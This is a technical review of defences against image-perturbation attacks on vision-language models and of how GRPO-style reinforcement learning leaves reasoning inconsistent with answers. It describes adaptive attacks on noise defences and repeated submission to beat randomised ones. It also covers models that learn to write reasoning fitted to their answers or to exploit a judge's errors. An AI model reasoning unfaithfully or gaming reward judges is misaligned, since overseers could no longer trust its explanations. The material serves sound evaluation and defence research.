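*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a TeCoA-style and a FARE-style encoder together and merges their weights. Compared with FARE at 4/255, the merged encoder raised average question-answering accuracy under attack from 20.7% to 23.0%, but lowered it on clean images from 48.0% to 45.0%.

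### Choosing a more robust encoder

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that an encoder's closeness to CLIP is the obstacle to making it robust. CLIP's developers did not train it to resist attacks, so some of its features depend on faint details that an attacker can change. An encoder can't reproduce such a feature exactly and also make it insensitive to small changes in the pixels.

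Without that constraint, the developer has to train the projection layer and language model to read the new features, which is expensive. Malik and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper test for choosing an encoder first. They freeze the candidate encoder φᵣ and fit a single matrix W that maps its features to CLIP's:

alignment loss = average of [1 − cos(φ₀(x), W φᵣ(x))]

(The algorithm in the paper's appendix uses squared distance instead of cosine similarity.) They then use CLIP's text encoder to classify images from the mapped features and measure accuracy under a weak attack at 1/255. High accuracy suggests that the encoder's features are robust and easy to relate to language.

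Two large encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, did well on this test. Both underwent adversarial training on image-text pairs from the web and then on ImageNet. Encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet alone did worse. The ranking held when Malik and colleagues built LLaVA models around AdvXL-H, AdvXL-G and one of the ImageNet-only encoders, ViT-B/16. Three encoders, two from the same family, are weak evidence that the test predicts success in general. The published test results also omit AdvXLCLIP-L, the encoder the paper finally recommends, which had the web-scale training but not the ImageNet stage.

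### How much the encoder helped

Malik and colleagues score captions with CIDEr, which counts the sequences of one to four words that a caption shares with human-written captions. It gives more weight to sequences that are rare in the dataset's captions, so matching "goggles" raises the score more than matching "a man". A caption with one false detail can still score well.

The next table shows average scores on two caption datasets and four question datasets, with 500 images from each. The attack, with a budget of 8/255, runs Auto-PGD against several reference answers, then attacks the surviving items again at higher numerical precision.

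| Encoder and training | Captions (CIDEr), clean → attacked | Questions (accuracy, %), clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 → 1.1 | 54.6 → 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 → 13.0 | 48.5 → 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 → 7.3 | 36.6 → 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 → 34.4 | 45.8 → 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 → 41.6 | 51.9 → 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial training of the VLM | 88.8 → 43.5 | 49.4 → 30.2 |
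| CLIP, adversarial training of the VLM | 54.8 → below 1 | 36.6 → below 1 |

AdvXLCLIP-L outperformed FARE under attack by 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points in accuracy, which are the paper's headline gains. It also did better than FARE on clean images, so greater robustness did not reduce accuracy here.

The size of the gain depends on the attack and the dataset. Under a single run of Auto-PGD with one reference answer, the gain on question answering was 6.6 points instead of 11.7. On VizWiz, which contains questions from blind users, FARE scored 23.9% under the strong attack and AdvXLCLIP-L scored 23.0%.

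AdvXLCLIP-L had far more adversarial training than FARE, on a different kind of data, so these results don't show that dropping the closeness constraint caused the improvement. The ImageNet-only ViT-B/16 was also trained without the constraint, and it did worse than FARE. It is a smaller model, but its result shows that dropping the constraint is not enough. The paper's conclusion that image-text training matters more than scale is also premature, because the encoders trained on image-text pairs also had large-scale adversarial training, and no encoder in the comparison had training at that scale without text.

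Retraining the language model doesn't seem to explain the gap between FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L. When Malik and colleagues fully fine-tuned the language model around FARE in an additional experiment, its COCO score on clean images rose from 108.7 in the main experiment to 117.9, but its score under the single attack at 8/255 fell from 48.6 to 46.7. AdvXLCLIP-L scored 81.0 under that attack.

In DAFT's tests, staying close to CLIP helped. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, training on captions alone gave a caption score of 30.1, training for closeness alone gave 39.2, and combining the two gave 41.5. Some of the benefit came from compatibility with the language model, which was not retrained, but closeness also improved CLIP's own classification under attack. A developer who can do only brief fine-tuning should probably keep the closeness constraint.

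Combining a robust encoder with an ordinary one does not preserve robustness. Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G raised the COCO score on clean images from 110.4 to 125.9 but lowered the score under attack at 8/255 from 75.6 to 10.9. Bhagwatkar and colleagues likewise found that attacking one of two encoders was enough to ruin the captions.

### Adversarial training of the whole VLM

Training can also include attacks on the VLM's full response. Malik and colleagues minimise the average of the worst-case loss:

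min over θ of the average over (x, q, y) of [max L(x + δ, q, y)], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the weights being trained, and L is the attacker's loss, computed over the whole correct response y. At each update, the developer runs three steps of PGD to find a harmful δ within 4/255, then changes the weights to make the correct response more probable for the altered image.

In their best version, they did this only during instruction tuning, the second stage of LLaVA's training, and updated the projection layer and language model but not the encoder. Updating the encoder as well lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. They conclude that this brief training damages the robust features the encoder learned in its much longer pretraining.

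With AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial training of the VLM added 1.9 CIDEr points on captions and 4.3 percentage points on questions under the strong attack. The gain on questions is probably real, since it appeared in all four datasets. The gain on captions is small enough that another training run might not reproduce it.

Scores on clean images fell by 2.4 points for question answering. The paper reports that the average caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1, but its scores for the two caption datasets, 112.8 and 64.8, average 88.8. If the separate scores are right, captioning lost 7.3 points on clean images and gained 1.9 under attack, a tradeoff few developers would want.

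In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) had already combined the two stages by adversarially pretraining CLIP from scratch and then applying adversarial instruction tuning. They report robustness gains of about 30% in captioning and 20% in question answering over earlier defences. Their model, Delta2, is one of the two adversarially trained models in McDonald and colleagues' reasoning tests.

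The same training made a VLM with an ordinary CLIP encoder worse. Its score on clean captions fell from 100.3 to 54.8. Under the single attack at 4/255, its caption score fell from 9.6 to 3.3 and its question score from 14.0% to 8.4%. Under the strong attack, it scored close to zero even before the training.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a robust encoder is a prerequisite. But the CLIP encoder was frozen in this experiment, so every attack could still corrupt its output. The language model then had to learn to respond correctly from features that no longer described the image, which may have taught it to rely less on images in general. The result shows that the rest of the model can't compensate for a fragile encoder. It doesn't show that adversarial training fails when it starts from CLIP, since TeCoA and FARE start there too.

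### Can a frozen encoder be robust?

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, try to avoid the loss of clean accuracy by leaving CLIP's weights unchanged. They replaced parts of CLIP with the matching parts of FARE, one after another, and found that most of the robustness came from the first layers. Changes to deeper layers mainly reduced accuracy on unfamiliar datasets.

The R-Adapt method changes only the beginning of the encoder. A filter removes the finest detail from the image, and a fixed set of vectors, called an anchor, replaces most or all of the output of the first attention layer. Across 16 classification datasets, a version that learns the anchor from 2,000 altered images reached 67.0% accuracy on clean images and 57.2% under attacks with perturbations of up to 4/255, compared with 56.2% and 52.8% for FARE.

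FARE's small loss under attack in the R-Adapt study is suspicious. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, FARE fell from 61.1% to 32.4% under the same set of standard attacks, AutoAttack, with the same budget. The two studies used overlapping but not identical datasets, and this is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The R-Adapt study may instead have computed its attack images for the ordinary CLIP and reused them on the defended models. Malik and colleagues found that such images barely affect FARE, with a COCO score of 114.1 at 8/255, against 117.9 on clean images. If the R-Adapt study did reuse its images, the evidence that robustness lies in the first layers is also in doubt, because changing those layers may only have stopped the images from transferring.

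R-Adapt also helped in LLaVA. Under an attack at 16/255, it raised the share of captions that named the original object from 21.3% to 85.3%, while the share on clean images fell only from 100% to 99.3%. However, naming one object is an easy test, and a stronger attack designed against R-Adapt might do more harm.

### Adding random noise

An attack image depends on many small changes working together. Random noise disrupts them, but moderate noise changes the encoder's features for a clean photograph very little. In LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, Malik and colleagues found that adding noise raised the cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71. With their adversarially trained model, noise hardly changed the similarity because it was already about 0.95.

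Noise raised the ordinary model's scores under attack from near zero to levels comparable with the robust models, while largely preserving its scores on clean images. The paper calls this a black-box defence, but the attacker has the model's weights and gradients and lacks only knowledge of how the defender processes the image.

An attacker who knows about the noise can search for a change that works on average across many noisy copies:

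maximise the average of L(x + δ + n, q, y) over random noise n

Malik and colleagues also tested an attack that included noise across the range used by the defender, and the defence still helped. But they warn that the protection doesn't extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker, who could average over more copies, search for longer or change the objective.

Even without a better search, the attacker may be able to submit the same image again. If the added noise leads to a correct answer in 70% of random draws, and each submission gets a new draw, five submissions have an 83% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. An evaluator should therefore report how often the defence fails over repeated draws, as well as its average accuracy.

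Changing the text is a weaker defence in these tests. Warning the ordinary model that the image might have been altered brought only marginal gains under the strong attack. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) goes further by rewording the question, splitting it into simpler ones and combining the answers. It reports consistent gains against several attacks without retraining. But if an attack has corrupted the encoder's output, every version of the question draws on the same corrupted features, and the answers may all contain the same mistake.

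### Did explanations become more stable?

The studies described here score classifications, captions and answers, so their results do not show whether explanations became more stable. Schlarmann and colleagues report that FARE performs better than TeCoA on chain-of-thought tasks, but this result does not measure whether the reasoning is true or supports the answer.

The nearest evidence comes from POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are present in an image. On clean images, the F1 score was 86.4 with CLIP, 77.1 with FARE and 84.8 with Malik and colleagues' adversarially trained model. FARE's lower score is a concern because a model that wrongly reports objects when asked about them may also cite them in its explanations. Its drop in performance on TextVQA is also a concern, since explanations often depend on small details such as a goggle strap or the words on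 a sign. An encoder that resists attacks by discarding such details could make explanations worse even on clean images.

Gains in robust accuracy do not show that explanations have become stable. In a hypothetical example, an undefended VLM under attack answers 20 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives false explanations for five of those answers. A defended VLM under the same attack answers 400 correctly and gives false explanations for 80 of them. Robust accuracy rises from 2% to 40%, but users see 16 times as many correct answers with false explanations.

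An evaluator could measure this by running the joint test of answers and explanations on LLaVA with CLIP, FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L, all publicly available.

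## What reinforcement learning does to explanations

Developers often train VLMs to reason using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which scores only the final answer, so training can improve the answers while making the reasoning less consistent with them. Several research groups measured this effect in 2025 and 2026 and tried to prevent it with extra rewards.

### How GRPO assigns credit

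The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning in text-only models. For each training question, the model writes a group of responses, often eight. A program scores them, typically giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a small extra reward for following the required format. The advantage of response i shows how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

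advantageᵢ = (rewardᵢ − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then raises the probability of every token in an above-average response and lowers it for every token in a below-average one. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change these probabilities. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty when the model moves away from a reference model.

Suppose a model writes four responses about a skier who is wearing goggles.

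| Response | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "A lens covers the eyes, so yes" | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| B | "The eyes are bare, so no" | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| C | "The eyes are bare, so no" | No | 0 | −1 |
| D | "A lens covers the eyes, so yes" | No | 0 | −1 |

Responses A and B earn the same reward, although B's reasoning is false and contradicts its answer. The advantage applies to the whole response, so training makes B's false reasoning more likely and D's sound reasoning less likely. Huang and colleagues identify both effects as causes of the growing gap between reasoning and answers.

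If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### More right answers, less agreement

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three mixtures of data, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The first mixture contained 32,000 questions about spatial relations and 15,000 about counting. The second added 2,100 geometry problems, which they hoped would keep the model's reasoning sound because such problems require explicit reasoning.

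The third mixture used the same questions as the second but added text to 40% of the spatial and counting ones. These additions were split equally among correct captions, wrong captions, correct opening thoughts and wrong opening thoughts. Using only wrong text would have taught the model to distrust every caption, whatever the image showed.

Accuracy rose during training on both ordinary questions and those with misleading text. Reasoning-answer consistency generally fell, even on ordinary questions. The geometry problems improved accuracy on most benchmarks but did not stop this decline.

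Training on right and wrong captions helped considerably against wrong captions, bringing accuracy close to its level on ordinary questions. It helped less against wrong opening thoughts, although the model had trained on those too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model can treat a caption as optional information but tends strongly to continue reasoning that has already begun.

One response shows how the model learned to resist false captions. The caption claimed that some books were closer to a set of shelves than a lamp was. The model first described the scene itself, concluded that the lamp was closer and answered correctly. In other cases, its new description only paraphrased the wrong caption. Consistency still drifted down relative to accuracy with this mixture.

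Changing the random seed sometimes affected the results more than changing the data did, so the apparent benefit of the geometry problems may be partly luck. The decline in consistency is less likely to be luck, because it appeared with all three mixtures.

The model also became more certain of its answer letters, even when the prompt suppressed its reasoning, a condition it never met in training. Its accuracy without reasoning improved only modestly and unevenly, so the added certainty may not mean that it had learned to answer without reasoning. The reasoning may still have been helping, even when its stated conclusion did not match the answer, or the model may have been unused to the altered prompt.

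### 719,000 training responses

Cao and colleagues examined about 719,000 responses from four Qwen models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The responses came from the early, middle and late stages of GRPO training on spatial questions, maths problems or visual puzzles. GPT-5 labelled whether each response's reasoning matched its answer.

Inconsistency occurred throughout training and often increased. It was more common on maths and puzzles than on spatial questions. When the reasoning and the answer disagreed, the answer was right more often than the reasoning's conclusion. One would expect this if training reinforces responses like B.

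The comparison may favour the answers, though, because reasoning that reaches no conclusion also counts as inconsistent, and a missing conclusion can't be right. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in Video-R1, so the pattern isn't universal.

### Rewarding agreement within a response

The strictest remedy is to give no credit for a correct answer unless the reasoning agrees with it. Zhao and colleagues tried this, using a Qwen3 model to judge agreement. When the training data contained no misleading text, the method kept reasoning and answers aligned and generally raised the share of ordinary questions answered correctly with consistent reasoning. It also required much more computation, because the judge had to evaluate responses during training.

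*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the reasoning supports the answer by using a slowly updated copy of the model instead of a separate judge. The method shows the copy the question and the reasoning, then calculates the probability the copy gives to the answer. A correct answer earns a bonus of 0.5 if this probability is at or above roughly the average for the group's correct answers. Wrong answers can't earn the bonus, so the method doesn't directly reward a wrong answer for matching its reasoning.

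Chen and colleagues tested the bonus on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with questions about what a person in a video should do next. Consistency rose from 57.9% with ordinary GRPO to 82.4%, and accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 46.7% to 53.4%. But they also removed the KL penalty, which they say restricts the reasoning. Removing the penalty alone raised consistency to 70.0% and accuracy to 51.3%, so the bonus accounts for about half of the gain in consistency and a third of the gain in accuracy. The KL penalty can't be the only cause of the fall in consistency, since consistency also fell in the runs by Zhao and colleagues that had no such penalty.

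ACRE, the method by Huang and colleagues, builds their option-shuffling test into training. On top of the ordinary reward for correctness, each response earns a bonus based on its answers before and after shuffling:

- 1 if both answers are right
- 0.9 if the answers differ and one of them is right
- 0.3 if both answers choose the same wrong option
- 0 otherwise

A correct first answer therefore loses only 0.1 if the reasoning fails to reproduce it. The larger effect is on wrong first answers, which can receive 0.9 if the reasoning leads to the right option the second time. This gives some credit to sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer.

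On MMVU, ACRE raised the consistency rate assigned by a judge from 79.7% with ordinary GRPO to 82.8%. The share of answers that stayed the same after shuffling rose from 49.8% to 74.6%, but this test closely resembles the training reward. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 points on three video benchmarks and 1.5 points on two maths benchmarks. Training took 24% more computation in a comparison on video data.

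Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier on about 90,000 of their labelled responses to estimate the probability that the reasoning supports the answer. Their method, CORA, calculates one advantage from correctness and format and another from the classifier's score, then adds them with weights α and β:

total advantage = α × task advantage + β × consistency advantage

The next table shows what these rewards would be for the four responses about the skier if the model's second answer in ACRE follows its reasoning, and if CORA's classifier gives 0.9 to matching responses and 0.1 to contradictory ones. It uses α = 1 and β = 0.5, as CORA does for puzzles, and leaves out format rewards.

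| Reward | A: sound, right | B: contradictory, right | C: matching, wrong | D: sound, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Credit only if consistent (Zhao and colleagues) | +1.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| GRPO-CARE | +1.3 | +0.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| ACRE | +1.0 | +0.9 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| CORA | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Only the strictest reward discourages response B. ACRE rewards A and B almost equally, but it penalises D, which describes the lens correctly and then answers wrongly, less than C, which describes bare eyes and answers "no". CORA penalises C less than D.

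### CORA's results on larger and smaller models

The table shows how CORA changed accuracy, followed by the inconsistency rate, relative to ordinary GRPO. All figures are percentage points.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | +0.3 / −5.3 | +0.5 / −1.3 | +0.6 / −0.9 | +0.5 / −0.7 |
| MathVision | −3.7 / +7.8 | +0.3 / −0.6 | +1.3 / −1.1 | +4.0 / −7.5 |
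| MathVista | +0.9 / −19.4 | +1.9 / +5.0 | −0.2 / −0.8 | +1.4 / −3.4 |
| PuzzleVQA | +12.3 / −0.1 | −1.1 / −8.7 | +5.0 / −25.2 | +0.5 / −12.9 |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | −1.1 / +2.5 | +1.4 / −1.2 | −0.1 / −11.2 | +0.6 / −10.0 |

Inconsistency fell in all ten tests of the 7B models, and accuracy rose in eight. On the two smaller models, inconsistency rose in three of ten tests and accuracy fell in three. The 2B model became less consistent and less accurate on MathVision and AlgoPuzzleVQA.

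The smaller models' reasoning is vacuous, so a consistency reward may barely distinguish between their responses, and the separate advantages may make this worse. If every response in a group has vacuous reasoning, the classifier's scores might all lie between 0.01 and 0.02. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation would turn these trivial differences into advantages as large as those for a real contradiction.

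Calculating separate advantages for the accuracy and consistency rewards helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B stay accurate. When Cao and colleagues instead added the rewards before calculating a single advantage, inconsistency on MathVista was 0.5%, compared with 6.5% for CORA, which keeps the advantages separate, but accuracy was 1.2 points lower. Late in training, many groups contain only correct answers, so differences in consistency determine almost the whole combined advantage. Chen and colleagues also found that their most consistent variant (86.4%) was less accurate than a model trained with neither a consistency reward nor a KL penalty.

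GPT-5 labelled the data for CORA's classifier and also judged the final results. If GPT-5 makes systematic mistakes, the model may have learned to exploit them, which would exaggerate the measured improvement. The classifier agreed with GPT-5's labels on 97% of held-out puzzle responses but only 81% of maths responses.

CORA made Qwen2.5-VL-7B's explanations match its answers more often, but a matching explanation was not a better sign that the answer was correct. Among responses with matching explanations, accuracy was slightly lower with CORA than with ordinary GRPO on three of the five benchmarks. On MathVision, the share of responses with a correct answer and a matching explanation rose from 9.1% to 15.5%, but the share with a wrong answer and a matching explanation rose from 30.2% to 53.8%.

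### Rewarding agreement between two questions

Jing and colleagues reward agreement between answers to two linked questions about the same image, without scoring the reasoning:

reward = accuracy + 0.5 × consistency

The consistency term is 1 or 0 and follows ConVBench's rule that two wrong answers also count as agreement. After Qwen2.5-VL-3B was trained on question pairs for 5,000 images, its consistency on ConVBench rose from 41.9% to 69.3% and its both-correct rate from 33.2% to 64.4%.

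Most of this gain came from the training questions. With a different set of 5,000 examples, the both-correct rate reached only 41.7%. The training questions closely resembled the test, since Jing and colleagues used the same kind of prompt to generate both. The ablation labelled as having no consistency reward only lowers the reward's weight from 0.5 to 0.3, so the study doesn't isolate the reward's full effect.

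Training on the consistency term alone still produced a both-correct rate of 61.7%, but this reward can reinforce errors. If the model gets the second question wrong in six of eight attempts, a wrong answer to the first question agrees with 75% of them and a right answer with only 25%. Including accuracy in the reward prevents this, because a correct answer then always receives a higher average reward than a wrong one.

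### Rewarding reasoning that leads to the right object

*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (Sun, Kao and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the model answers by drawing a box around an object. For example, a user might ask for something to hold soapy water, and the model should find the bucket. Ordinary training rewards the overlap between the model's box and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the boxes that this training newly corrected, 15.8% came with reasoning about a different object, 2.4 times the rate before training.

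Their method, Rita, adds two rewards. The thinking reward, T, is the average probability that the model gives to each token of the correct answer after its own reasoning. Using the correct answer matters because a model can give high probability to a wrong answer that fits its reasoning. The consistency reward is:

consistency reward = (overlap − 0.1) × T

Rita gives both rewards equal weight, so their sum is T × (0.9 + overlap). Reasoning that supports the right object is rewarded even when the box misses the object, and about twice as much when the box is perfect. The consistency reward alone would penalise sound reasoning when the box misses, which may explain why adding it without the thinking reward slightly lowered performance.

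With both rewards, the reasoning named the right object in 86.6% of responses to typical requests, up from 83.7%, and in 75.0% of responses to unusual ones, up from 71.5%. The share of responses with both the right object and a correct box rose by about two points for each kind of request. With a 3B model, Rita located 65.2% of objects correctly, compared with 60.4% for supervised training. These gains are modest, but Rita rewards reasoning for being correct, whereas CORA's consistency score rewards any match between reasoning and answer.

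### When a consistency reward meets misleading text

Zhao and colleagues also combined their consistency reward with the mixture containing right and wrong hints, but training became unstable and often collapsed. They had expected the reward to keep the reasoning aligned while the hints taught the model to resist misleading text.

In one example, a false caption placed celery sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates. A model trained on hints without the consistency reward described the image and correctly answered "carrot sticks". The model trained with both hints and the reward copied the caption as its reasoning and answered "celery sticks". In another case, a wrong opening thought placed one person to the right of another. The model wrote one sentence concluding "right" and gave that as its answer to a yes-or-no question.

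Zhao and colleagues hypothesise that helpful hints caused the collapse. When a caption is right, copying it gives a correct answer with matching reasoning, which earns the full reward. Copying a wrong caption earns nothing, but this discourages copying only if other responses in the group earn more.

When the opening thoughts are wrong, other responses may rarely do better, because the open models rarely retracted a false start and the consistency reward gives no credit for contradicting one. Most groups would then contain only unrewarded responses, from which the model would learn nothing, while it would still be rewarded for copying correct opening thoughts. This would explain why adding the consistency reward removed much of the benefit of training on misleading text, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

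### Do the results conflict?

The results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhao and colleagues also found that rewarding consistency worked on ordinary questions. It failed when they added misleading text, which the other studies did not do. ACRE tested robustness only by shuffling answer options, and the main evaluations of GRPO-CARE, CORA, ConVLM (the model by Jing and colleagues) and Rita used neither misleading captions nor attacked images. Their gains therefore don't show that the models would resist either.

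The rewards also differ enough that if one fails, the others might not. GRPO-CARE still gives credit for a correct answer that contradicts a false opening thought, so groups with such answers would still provide a training signal. Rita rewards reasoning that makes the correct answer more likely, even before the model gets the answer right. Either might avoid the collapse, but Rita would also reward copying a correct caption. Testing this would require training each method on the same mixture of right and wrong hints, with several seeds.

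### Reasoning that merely fits the answer

A model can get a consistency reward by basing its answer on its reasoning or by writing reasoning to match an answer it would have given anyway. The second may be easier to learn, especially for a model that can already answer correctly without reasoning. A judge that only compares conclusions can't distinguish between the two.

Replacing the judge with a probability doesn't solve this. Once the reasoning contains "so yes", the answer "yes" becomes likely whatever came before. GRPO-CARE could therefore reward the stated conclusion instead of the evidence, as could Rita if the reasoning only names the right object. ACRE's shuffling has the same weakness.

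Removing the stated conclusion before calculating the reward would make this harder, because the remaining text would have to contain enough evidence to make the correct answer more likely. That still wouldn't show that the evidence came from the image, so an evaluator would also need to edit the image and ask the question again.
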